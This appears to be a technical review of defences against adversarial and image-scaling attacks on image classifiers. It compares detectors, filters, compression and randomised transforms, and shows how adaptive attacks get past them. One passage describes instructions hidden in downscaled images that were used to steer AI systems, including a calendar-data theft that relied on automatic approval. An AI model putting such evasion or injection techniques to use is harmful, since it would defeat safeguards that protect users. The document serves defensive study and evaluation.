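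Quiring and colleagues then attacked their own filters. They worked out how to change a window's pixels to give its median a chosen value, and proved that this change is the smallest possible when windows do not overlap. The median filter resisted the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter withstood more. Changing even 20% left clear traces. In a user study of the attack on the median filter, participants noticed the hidden picture in the vast majority of cases.

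Quiring and colleagues could not derive a general guarantee. The size of the change depends on how far the attacker's value is from the existing median. In their tests it was large because the source and target were unrelated photographs.

### Checking instead of repairing

A detector looks for attack images and passes the rest on unchanged. Quiring and colleagues (2023) point out that repair stops an attack without revealing that one took place. A detector can alert the operator, help trace the attacker and protect a system whose scaler nobody can replace.

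It can also scan training images before anyone uses them, since attackers can use scaling to hide a backdoor in them. A backdoor is a small mark that trains a model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the mark appears.

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines three checks by majority vote. The first shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the upload. This only blurs an ordinary photograph, but it turns an attack image into the hidden picture. The second replaces each pixel with the lowest value in its neighbourhood, which tends to expose the hidden picture. The third searches the image's frequency spectrum, a map of its repeating patterns, for extra bright points caused by the regular spacing of an attacker's changes.

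Kim and colleagues chose the detection thresholds on one set of images and tested them on another, with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images. When they used examples of the attack to set the thresholds, the detector was 99.9% accurate, missing 0.2% of attacks and raising no false alarms. With thresholds based on ordinary images alone, it was 99.8% accurate, missing 0.2% of attacks and raising 0.1% false alarms. Three commercial image-recognition services failed to recognise the hidden picture in most of the attack images that the detector missed, so most of those attacks would probably have failed anyway.

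When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose ten uploads in a million are attacks. A detector that catches all ten and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 1,000 ordinary uploads, so 99% of its alarms would be false. A test on 1,000 ordinary images can't establish a much lower rate, because even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

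Running time depends heavily on how the detector compares images. On a desktop computer with an Intel i5 processor, the spectrum check took 3 milliseconds per image. The other two checks took 11 milliseconds each when they compared images by mean squared error. They took 137 and 174 milliseconds with SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Running all three checks one after another would take about 25 milliseconds with mean squared error and 314 with SSIM.

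Some of these checks did much worse when Quiring and colleagues tested them in 2023 on ImageNet photographs, with varied scaling ratios and seven combinations of library and algorithm. The spectrum check scored 50%, no better than guessing. The lowest-value check scored 65% with mean squared error and 85% with SSIM. The check that shrinks and enlarges the image still scored 98.5% with mean squared error.

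Quiring and colleagues also question an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues, who recommended mean squared error for their checks and rejected PSNR as ineffective. PSNR is calculated directly from mean squared error, so a threshold on either should separate the images equally well. Quiring and colleagues suspect a numerical overflow in the evaluation code.

Because the defender knows the scaler and the target size, their own spectrum detectors can calculate where an attack's peaks must appear. This helps to distinguish attacks from ordinary photographs with repeating patterns, such as a car's radiator grille, which can also produce peaks. One detector, peak distance, measures how far the strongest peaks are from the expected positions, and it classified every image correctly. Another detector runs the selective median filter and uses SSIM to compare the result with the upload. Its accuracy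 was 99.8%, with 0.05% false alarms. But the test set contained only about 290 ordinary photographs, so even with a perfect score, the true false-alarm rate could be around 1%.

Small changes are much harder to detect. When the attacker hid only a 225-pixel black square in the shrunken picture, the best detector, which compared spectra, had an accuracy of 89.8% but caught only about 81% of the attacks. Its accuracy was higher because half the test images were ordinary, and it wrongly flagged only 1.1% of those. The best detector that compared pixels had an accuracy of 76.4%, which works out to catching only about 54% of the attacks.

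An attacker who knows about a spectrum detector can also disguise the evidence by adding misleading peaks. Quiring and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy of peak distance to 61.9% on attacks that replaced the whole picture, and 99.3% of the attacks still worked. The disguised images lost some brightness and contrast.

Quiring and colleagues argue that detectors based on the median filter are harder to evade, because the attacker would have to alter the neighbouring pixels as well. They base this on the earlier tests of the filter and did not run new attacks. They recommend combining spectrum and pixel checks, since spectrum checks are better at finding small changes but easier to fool.

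### What happens to a flagged image?

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues considered detection alone insufficient because a system must still handle the images it rejects. This is a minor problem when assembling a training set, since dropping a suspicious image loses one example among thousands. A service that labels customers' pictures has to refuse the upload, ask for another or pay someone to inspect it. A system that must respond in real time may be unable to do any of these.

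Repair always gives the model an image, but Kim and colleagues object that it can reduce the quality of the model's inputs. This objection is weak for the median filter, which seems to change the model's prediction on only about 1% of ordinary images. Some of those new predictions may be correct, whereas a customer whose image is refused gets no prediction. The objection is stronger for the random filter, which changed about 10% of predictions with nearest-neighbour scaling.

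A service can combine detection and repair. A detector that runs the median filter has already produced a repaired image by the time it raises an alarm, so the service could record the alarm and classify the repaired image. After a false alarm, it would classify a slightly altered picture instead of refusing the upload. To save time, the service could run a fast spectrum check on every upload and repair only the flagged images, but an attacker who evaded the check would also avoid the repair.

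### When the attacker needs only a small change

The two filters and the Decamouflage checks were originally tested against an attacker hiding an unrelated picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) considers an attacker who wants to make an adversarial example and uses the scaler only to make the changes it needs harder to see at full size.

Quiring and colleagues' attacker needs to know nothing about the model, and the finished image works on any model with the same preprocessing. In Gao and colleagues' main tests, the attacker can't see inside the model either, but can send it thousands of images and use the label returned for each to design an image for that particular model. This attacker can also work out which scaler and filter the service uses by trying the likely combinations.

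Gao and colleagues consider their threat model the same as that of earlier work because the attacker never sees the model's internals. Quiring and colleagues disagreed and left the attack out of their 2023 detection tests. The distinction does little to reduce the risk to a public service that answers anyone's queries.

Suppose the model makes a mistake once the shrunken picture changes by δ, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If an unsafe scaler copies one pixel from each β × β block, this attacker needs to alter only that pixel, and the full-size picture also changes by δ. With area scaling, the smallest sufficient change alters all β² pixels in each block equally, for a total change of β · δ. The unsafe scaler therefore reduces the necessary change by a factor of β.

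Gao and colleagues' results on photographs of faces fit this calculation well. After 20,000 queries, the median change was 3.58 when they attacked the model directly. When they attacked through the scaler, the median change, divided by the scaling ratio to allow for image size, was 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5. These ratios favour the attacker because OpenCV's bilinear scaling copies single pixels at odd whole-number ratios.

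The next table shows the success rate of one of their attacks on ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 3, with the same limit on the size of the change throughout.

| What the attacker faces | After 10,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Unsafe scaler and model | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Median filter, unsafe scaler and model | 39.2% | 67.0% |

The median filter removes much of the advantage that the scaler gives the attacker: about 35 of 41 percentage points after 10,000 queries, and 23 of 37 after 20,000. Gao and colleagues also had to adapt their search to the filter, because otherwise the attack succeeded only 34% of the time after 20,000 queries. They still count the filter as a failure because the attacker does better than against the model alone.

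The filter is weaker here because an adversarial example needs only small changes. The attacker's values are therefore already close to the medians, and few neighbouring pixels have to change. Quiring and colleagues could not give a general guarantee for the same reason.

All three Decamouflage checks also failed. The changes were too small for the pixel comparisons to distinguish attack images from ordinary ones, and the attack created no extra peaks for the spectrum check to count.

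Only the random filter withstood the attack. It chooses each usable neighbour with equal probability, so its average result over many draws is a plain average of the window, much as in area scaling. The attacker then gains no extra advantage from the scaler, although the model itself is as vulnerable as before. Area scaling offers similar protection without the noise, but it must read the whole image. Gao and colleagues recommend scalers that are safe by design over add-on defences, but acknowledge that switching may require different libraries, reduce performance or require retraining the model.

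The attack is cheap enough to use on a real service. Gao and colleagues tested it on 100 images using Tencent's commercial image-analysis service, at $1.18 per image for 3,000 queries. Exploiting the scaler raised the success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%, under a looser limit on the size of the change to the image.

### Limits, previews and confirmation

The attacks that Trail of Bits reported in August 2025 used hidden instructions to control what a system does, not just how it labels a picture. The company recommends limiting upload dimensions, avoiding downscaling, showing users the image the model receives and asking them to confirm sensitive actions.

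A size limit protects the system by capping the scaling ratio. If a model takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, a limit of 1,120 pixels per side keeps the ratio at 5 or below. In the 2020 user study, most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed only at ratios above 5. The limit would not stop Gao and colleagues' attack, which worked at ratios of 3 and 5. It would also exclude a 12-megapixel phone photograph unless the user shrank it first. If the user's device shrank the image with an unsafe scaler, the hidden instruction could appear then instead.

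A lower downscaling ratio also helps against some attacks that pixel repair can't address. A selective filter would have no unread neighbours to work from in the textured scenes that Zhao and colleagues generated, because the scaler read every pixel. These attacks rarely worked at lower ratios.

If a system never downscales images, the person and the model receive the same pixels. When the model has a fixed input size, the system must reject larger images, crop them or cut them into pieces. A model that accepts larger images needs more computation to process them, typically at least in proportion to the number of pixels.

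A preview adds little computation because the system has already made the smaller image, but the user has to look at every preview and notice when something is wrong. That may be reasonable in a chat with an assistant, but previews don't help when a program submits thousands of images unattended.

Asking the user to confirm an action leaves the image unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or detail. The theft of calendar data that Trail of Bits demonstrated relied partly on automatic approval. Confirmation can also stop harmful actions when the instruction arrives by another route, such as a web page. But an assistant that has to ask before every email saves its user less time, and someone who sees many requests may start approving them without reading. A classifier that only returns a label has no action to confirm, so its protection has to come from the scaler, a filter or a limit on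 uploads.

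## What do blurring, compression and coarser colours cost in accuracy and detail?

Safer resizing does not fix the model's own weaknesses. An attacker can still make an adversarial example by spreading small changes over many pixels, and researchers have tried to remove those changes with ordinary image-processing tools such as blurring, JPEG compression and coarser colours. These tools are easy to add and treat every image the same way. They work only if the attacker's changes are smaller or finer than the details the model needs.

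### What the filters do to an image

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A common 3×3 version gives the centre pixel a weight of 4/16, its four side neighbours 2/16 each and the four corners 1/16 each. A median filter takes the middle value of the neighbourhood instead.

Suppose a 3×3 patch of nearly flat grey has the rows (100, 102, 98), (101, 100, 99) and (100, 101, 99), and an attacker raises the centre pixel from 100 to 108. The blur now gives

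(4 × 108 + 2 × (102 + 101 + 99 + 101) + (100 + 98 + 100 + 99)) / 16 = 1,635/16 ≈ 102.2

for the centre. Without the attack it would give 100.2, so the blur shrinks a change of eight levels to two. The median is 100 in both cases, and the change disappears.

Suppose the patch shows a thin dark line on pale paper, and each row is (200, 20, 200). The blur changes the centre pixel from 20 to 110, which halves the line's contrast. The median filter changes the pixel to 200, because six of the nine values are 200, and this deletes the line. An attacker can avoid both filters by raising all nine pixels of the grey patch by eight levels, because the average and the median then also rise by eight.

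Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a 24-bit image can contain 16,777,216 colours. With three bits each for red, green and blue, only 512 remain. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposed this defence along with median smoothing, reduces values between 0 and 1 to i bits by multiplying them by 2ⁱ − 1 and rounding to a whole number. When i is 3, scaling the results back to the usual 0–255 range gives eight levels about 36 apart.

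Rounding removes an attacker's change from 100 to 108, because both values become 109. But near a rounding boundary, a change of one level can grow to 36, because 91 becomes 73 and 92 becomes 109. An attacker who can change each value by up to eight levels can push 112 of the 256 possible values across a boundary.

JPEG compression also rounds values, but it rounds the strengths of patterns rather than the values of single pixels. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for most of the finer patterns. In the standard table of steps for brightness, which common encoders use at quality 50, the step for the finest pattern is 99, so a strength of 40 becomes 0 and a strength of 60 becomes 99.

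Total-variation denoising looks for a smoother image that stays close to the input. In its simplest form, total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 17 for the grey patch and 41 after the attacker's change. The usual method chooses the image z that minimises

½ · Σ (zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · TV(z)

where x is the input and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. In a single row of pixels, a bar w pixels wide on a flat background loses 2λ/w levels of contrast, until it vanishes. A line one pixel wide therefore fades five times as much as one that is five pixels wide.

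### Why removing information can help a model

A fixed transformation can't add information about what an image shows. If Y is the correct label, X the image and g the filter, then

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This result is called the data-processing inequality. The consequence for accuracy is easy to see without it. Any classifier h that works on filtered images is also a classifier of the originals, because h(g(x)) depends only on x. The best possible classifier of the originals is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible classifier of the filtered images. This holds for attacked images too.

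A filter can still help in practice, though, because a model in use is not the best possible classifier. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, measured this with random noise rather than an attack. A small network classified 74.5% of CIFAR-10's tiny photographs correctly, but only 31.9% after strong noise was added. The same type of network scored 60.3% on the noisy images when trained and run behind a smoothing filter. The filter discarded information, but it also used the fact that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which the unfiltered network had failed to learn.

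A filter helps most against an attacker when it gives the same output for the attacked image and the original, because the model must then give the same answer for both. For the same reason, the model can't distinguish unattacked images that the filter makes identical. In the hand-worked example, the median filter removes the attacker's change, but it also makes paper with a thin line look the same as blank paper.

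Stalder and colleagues describe a filter's protection by how strongly it shrinks a change to the image. If the filter multiplies a pattern of changes by a factor λ below 1, the attacker needs to start with a pattern 1/λ times as large. For the 3×3 blur, λ is 0 for stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next, so the blur removes them completely. For a uniform change λ is 1, so the blur offers no protection. Their theory assumes an ideal filter that shrinks every departure from a clean image and leaves clean images untouched. They acknowledge that every real filter alters clean images, and a blur also fails to shrink uniform changes.

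### Early results against attackers unaware of the filter

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet, including JPEG at quality 75, three-bit colour and a version of total-variation denoising that discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. Another, image quilting, rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches taken from a library of a million clean ones. The attackers in these tests knew the model but not the transformation.

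Without retraining, a ResNet-50 classifier correctly classified 30–40% of attacked images when they were first processed with total-variation denoising or quilting, compared with almost none when undefended. Its undefended accuracy on clean images was about 76%. After Guo and colleagues retrained the network on transformed images, its clean accuracy was 66.29% with total-variation denoising and 69.66% with quilting, drops of about 10 and 6 percentage points.

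Tests from 2018 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images show how the loss of accuracy depends on a filter's strength. The classifier, a ResNet-v2 50, was not retrained. The last column gives its accuracy when an attacker unaware of the filter could change each colour value by up to four levels.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.59% | – | 7.49% |
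| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.83% | 0.76 | 55.18% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32% | 3.27 | 61.47% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 7.87 | 62.43% |
| Median, 3×3 | 71.05% | 4.54 | 60.09% |
| Median, 5×5 | 58.48% | 17.11 | 53.59% |
| Total variation, light | 73.31% | 2.28 | 59.60% |
| Total variation, heavy | 69.14% | 6.45 | 62.40% |

Light filtering provides most of the benefit. JPEG compression at quality 90 lowers accuracy on clean images by less than one point and recovers almost 48 points on attacked ones. Lowering the quality from 50 to 20 reduces accuracy on clean images by another 4.6 points and gains only 1.0 on attacked ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than 83% of inputs were attacks. The 5×5 median filter gives lower accuracy than the 3×3 version on both clean and attacked images.

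JPEG was also at least 22 times faster than total-variation denoising. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that this denoising is slow because it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input. On these figures, JPEG seems to offer a very good trade-off between security and performance.

### What remained when attackers knew the filter

Athalye and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the defences that Guo and colleagues had proposed. They attacked JPEG compression and three-bit colour with BPDA, which ignores the filter when computing gradients. Total-variation denoising and quilting also involve randomness, so for those they combined BPDA with averaging over random draws.

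Accuracy behind the strongest defence fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered. The attacker could also choose which wrong label the model gave, every time. Guo and colleagues had expected randomness and the lack of a usable gradient to make their best defences hard to get around. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works, but this protection would depend on keeping the details secret.

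A service that retrained its network for total-variation denoising would misclassify about ten more of every 100 clean images than before, and would gain little or no protection against an attacker who knew the filter.

A filter can fail to stop an attack but still make it more visible. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested one-bit colour, which turns every pixel black or white, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on every image, but the average size of the change it made rose from 1.38 to 3.86, a factor of 2.8. MNIST suits coarser colours because its digits are already nearly black and white and so lose little detail. The same filter would remove most of the shading from a photograph.

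### Fixed filters against noise and adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues provide a more recent comparison on CIFAR-10. Their preferred filter is the bilateral filter, which weights each neighbour q of a pixel p by two bell-shaped functions:

weight(q) ∝ G(distance between p and q) · G(difference in colour between p and q)

A neighbouring pixel gets less weight if it is far away or has a very different colour. In the earlier patch with the thin line, the pale pixels would have almost no influence on the dark ones, so the line would remain visible. The attacker's change from 100 to 108 would still shrink, because the neighbouring pixels are similar enough to have an influence.

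The table shows results for a small network at a budget of about 8/255. Each network was trained with its own defence. The last column shows results under an attack that averages over random draws.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Standard gradient attack | Attack with averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
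| Random noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then 50 bilateral passes | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial training (a fast version) | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The fixed filters lowered clean accuracy by about five points and left robust accuracy near 1%. The clean figure is rough because accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points for JPEG. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most half a point for both filters, so there is little doubt that they failed. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less than any of the preprocessing defences and did best against the averaging attack. Combining noise and filtering did better than adversarial training against one attack that minimises the size of the change, with 56.6% accuracy compared with 20.9%.

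Stalder and colleagues then added their preprocessor to larger networks that already used adversarial training. They tested these with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and with a version of it that averages over randomness. The networks without the preprocessor involve no randomness, so their score on ordinary AutoAttack is the right baseline for both versions.

| Network | Clean, without → with | AutoAttack, without → with | With preprocessor, averaging |
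| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-4, 400 training epochs | 87.44% → 86.32% | 58.28% → 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, 50 filter passes | 88.96% → 87.70% | 61.60% → 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs, 80 filter passes | 88.96% → 88.24% | 61.60% → 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs, 80 filter passes | 90.12% → 90.52% | 64.40% → 73.08% | 70.9% |

Stalder and colleagues summarise the gain in robust accuracy as 6 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack and 2 to 6 with averaging. The gains calculated from the pairs in the table are 7.0 to 9.0 and 2.1 to 6.5 points. In the weakest case, averaging removes about 70% of the apparent gain. Clean accuracy falls by at most 1.3 points and rises by 0.4 in the longest training run. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of 0.4 could be chance.

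The largest network scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the previous record holder. With averaging, it scored 73.00%, below the record. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.12% against 93.68%. The stronger argument for this preprocessor is that the network came close to the record with about 35% of the training computation.

Some of the remaining gain may also be an artefact of the attacks used to measure it. Stalder and colleagues designed an attack that follows the filter but leaves out the noise, and the preprocessor's advantage at large budgets shrank noticeably against it. They suspect that the filter had partly hidden useful gradients from the other attacks. Some advantage remained against the new attack, so the combination seems to make adversarially trained networks somewhat more robust. The evidence for using a fixed filter alone is much weaker.

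### Trained filters and a puzzling JPEG result

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) trains its filters instead of choosing them by hand. Each filter is a very small network that adds a correction to the image, and the system picks one of four at random for each input. The training rewards correct answers and penalises filters whose gradients point in similar directions. This is meant to make a change designed to get through one filter fail against the others.

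In Guesmi and Shafique's tests on ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-v2 had a clean accuracy of 84.66% with DRIFT but only 44.97% with JPEG compression at quality 50. The JPEG figure probably overstates the accuracy lost to compression. The other three models they tested scored between 74.07% and 80.95% with the same JPEG setting, and in the 2018 tests that setting lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-v2 50 by only 3.3 points.

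The figure also conflicts with other results in the same table. With JPEG compression at quality 50, the ResNet-v2 scored 62.43% and 65.61% under two of the attacks, about 20 points higher than on clean images. Attacks should not improve accuracy. A mistake in preparing the clean images for the model could explain this, but the results don't confirm it.

We can't tell how much DRIFT reduces accuracy on clean images, because Guesmi and Shafique don't report the accuracy of the undefended models. DRIFT's clean accuracy of 84.66% is nine points above that of the undefended ResNet-v2 50 in the 2018 tests, so the test images or the trained models probably differ. The test set also seems to have been small, at about 189 images, because every JPEG score for the ResNet-v2 is a multiple of 1/189. With that many images, the 95% margin of error on DRIFT's clean accuracy would be about 5 points either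 way.

Most of DRIFT's high robustness scores come from tests against attackers who don't know the filters exist. At a budget of 4/255, the ResNet-v2 kept 76.19% accuracy against such an attacker. It kept 53.78% against one who averages gradients over the filters, or 50.12% under AutoAttack, while JPEG fell to 0% in both cases. Guesmi and Shafique also report 60.19% for an attack that adds BPDA, but this is a weaker test of DRIFT because BPDA replaces the filters' already usable gradients with an approximation.

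One of their experiments shows that accuracy against an unaware attacker is a poor measure of robustness. When they trained the filters without the penalty for similar gradients, robust accuracy against that attacker was 75.66%, almost the same as for the full method, but it was 3.70% against an attacker who knew the defence.

Even the adaptive figures depend on how many random draws the attacker averages at each step. The main tests used five. For another model, ViT-B/16, robust accuracy fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. If the four filters are equally likely, five draws miss at least one of them 77% of the time, ten draws 22% and twenty draws 1%. An attacker could avoid missing any by averaging the gradients through all four filters. The figure for twenty draws is therefore a better guide to DRIFT's protection than the headline result, and a stronger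 attack might lower it further.

Guesmi and Shafique checked whether DRIFT was merely hiding its gradients and found that the gradients were well behaved. Such checks are helpful but not conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence based on random noise can pass the usual checks even when its apparent strength comes from obscured gradients.

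### Which details disappear?

Average accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on tasks that depend on a few pixels. A 3×3 median filter removes any line one pixel wide. It also removes any isolated spot of up to four pixels, because the spot cannot fill five of the nine places in the window. A 5×5 filter removes lines two pixels wide and isolated spots of up to 12 pixels. This helps explain why the larger window lowered a general classifier's accuracy by 17.1 points in the 2018 tests, while the smaller one lowered it by 4.5.

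For text, stroke width matters more than image size. Small print often has strokes only one or two pixels wide, and a median filter can delete them while leaving the rest of the page almost unchanged. Accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell in a similar way when Lin and colleagues shrank the images before purification. A boat in a satellite image or a bird far from the camera can also be lost this way if it covers only a few pixels.

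Medical images can depend on faint differences as well as small ones. If a shadow on a scan is 20 levels darker than the tissue around it, three-bit colour has about a 45% chance of rounding both to the same level, which erases the shadow. Otherwise the difference grows to about 36 levels, which makes the shadow look much more pronounced than it is. Either change could affect a diagnosis.

The bilateral filter preserves high-contrast details better than faint ones. At the colour setting that Stalder and colleagues used for most of their CIFAR-10 passes, a neighbouring pixel that differs by 180 levels has practically no influence, so black print on white paper stays sharp. One that differs by 20 levels still gets about 29% of the weight of an identical pixel, before the filter accounts for distance, so the edge of the faint shadow softens. The noise they add can obscure the shadow more than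 the filter does, because its standard deviation is about 46 levels, more than twice the shadow's depth. Smoothing can still recover a shadow that covers many pixels.

Filtering also reduces accuracy more when images have low resolution. The bilateral filter lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, but by only 1.2 points on Imagenet10, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes. A five-pixel window covers 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image and about 2% of one 224 pixels wide. The filter settings and classes differed between the tests, so resolution may not explain the whole gap.

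For the same reason, a filter usually does less damage if it runs before the image is shrunk. When a 4,000-pixel photograph is reduced to 224 pixels, a line one pixel wide mostly disappears anyway, so deleting it beforehand makes little difference to the model. But filtering first also gives weaker protection, because an attacker can make the same change across a whole block of source pixels, and a 3×3 filter will let most of it through.

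### How much does retraining recover?

A filter can reduce clean accuracy by removing information, but also by producing images unlike those on which the model trained. Retraining can correct only the second problem. The clean cost is the sum of two differences:

- the original model's accuracy on original images, minus the retrained model's accuracy on filtered images;
- the retrained model's accuracy on filtered images, minus the original model's accuracy on filtered images.

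Retraining can recover the accuracy a network loses because it is unfamiliar with processed images, but not the accuracy it loses because processing removes detail. With image quilting, the loss seems to come mainly from unfamiliarity. Guo and colleagues found that quilting severely reduced the clean accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs, but after retraining the network scored only about six points below its undefended accuracy. They also suggest that random cropping did well without retraining because the network had already seen random crops during training.

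Results from Stalder and colleagues suggest that recovering the accuracy lost to filtering depends on the network and the length of training. Their small network, trained with the bilateral filter, still lost 5.5 points of accuracy. The larger WRN-28-10, trained with noise as well as filtering, lost 0.7 points after 400 epochs and nothing after 2,400. Accuracy lost in a short training run therefore does not always reflect a permanent loss of information.

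Retraining also makes the model depend on the filter's settings. In the 2018 JPEG tests, a model retrained at one quality setting did best on images compressed at that setting. Matching the quality number may not reproduce the training conditions, since different programs can use different rounding tables for the same number. Changing the encoder, or resizing after compression instead of before, could bring back some of the accuracy loss that retraining removed. Developers can reduce this risk by using the same code in training and deployment, as they should for ordinary decoding and resizing.

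Some filters can be used at a different strength in operation than in training with little loss of clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues trained their small network with 10 bilateral passes and then used 50 in operation. Clean accuracy fell only from 67.9% to 67.4%, while robust accuracy under the averaging attack rose from 18.9% to 30.8%. A developer could therefore adjust the strength of this filter without training the model again. Someone using a model through another company's service can't retrain it on filtered images in the first place, so they have to accept the full loss of clean accuracy.

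## What does randomness in preprocessing cost?

A fixed filter fails against an informed attacker largely because the attacker can run the same filter and adjust an image until it gets past. Randomness makes this harder. If a service rotates each upload by a random angle, an attacker may know the range of angles but can't know the angle for the next upload, so the altered image has to fool the model for most of the possible angles. The selective random filter applies the same idea to the pixels that a scaler reads.

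The model also has to handle images at every angle, including those from honest users, which is why random rotation lowered clean accuracy in the *BiRQA* tests. A defender can recover some of the lost accuracy by training the model on rotated images, or by classifying several rotated copies of each image and taking a vote. But training can remove the protection along with the errors, and classifying several copies multiplies the running time.

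### A barrage of transformations

Attackers deal with a random rotation by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called EOT. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to make the set of possibilities too large for this to work. Their defence, BaRT, applies several randomly chosen transformations in a random order, each with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts the transformations into ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, zooming and colour changes. Choosing and ordering five of the ten groups gives 30,240 sequences, before counting the settings.

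Each component was a weak defense alone, but Raff and colleagues reported that combining them gave up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work under attack. A post on NVIDIA's developer site gives that accuracy as 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the model's top five guesses.

Longer sequences of transformations reduce clean accuracy more. In tests by Guesmi and Shafique, going from five transformations to ten lowered it by 10.6 to 14.3 percentage points on four ImageNet models. ViT-B/16, for instance, fell from 68.78% to 54.50%. Choosing the sequence takes little time, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that an ordinary processor can do it efficiently.

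*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the original evaluation of BaRT had used too weak an attack. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through those networks. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels within about 11 places of it, so they can't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further.

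Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an attack budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. Accuracy fell to 52.3% under the attack through the imitations, to 36.5% when the attack ignored the transformations in computing the gradient, and to 25.2% when it used the exact gradient wherever one existed.

They then tried to build the strongest defence of this type, with 33 kinds of transformation and automatically tuned settings, and the strongest attack against it. Standard EOT computes the model's loss on each random draw and averages the results. Their attack averaged the model's raw class scores across draws and then computed the loss once, which made the gradient less noisy. It also gave more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and used momentum to carry information from one step to the next. On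 Imagenette, the defence had 70.8% accuracy under standard EOT and 6.3% under the new attack.

The table compares this defence with adversarial training. The budget is 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| System | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
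| The same, with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

On Imagenette, TRADES loses 1.6 more points of clean accuracy than the random transformations but correctly classifies five times as many images under attack. On CIFAR-10, it is more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Combining the two approaches helped little on Imagenette, because the attack needs more than a thousand steps to reach full strength and Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training.

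*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) rates BaRT more favourably, as one of the few defences that keep some robustness against an attack designed for them, and cites 29% robustness on CIFAR-10. This is fair for CIFAR-10, though adversarial training still does much better. BaRT does poorly on larger photographs. Guesmi and Shafique later measured its robustness on ImageNet at between 5% and 11% under an adaptive gradient attack with a budget of only 4/255.

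AutoAttack missed most of the weakness that Sitawarin and colleagues found in their Imagenette defence. Even when the attack averaged over ten random draws, the defence kept 85.5% accuracy, only 3.6 points below its clean accuracy. AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may just be an unlucky draw when the defence is random. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a random defence works.

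### Randomness that averages itself out

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) examined whether attackers of random defences had needed EOT. They first tested a defence that rotates images by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 50 gradient computations, an attacker fooled the model on every image, both with EOT (ten steps with five random rotations each) and without it (50 ordinary steps with one rotation each). When the attacker had to force a particular wrong label, both methods succeeded 99.0% of the time.

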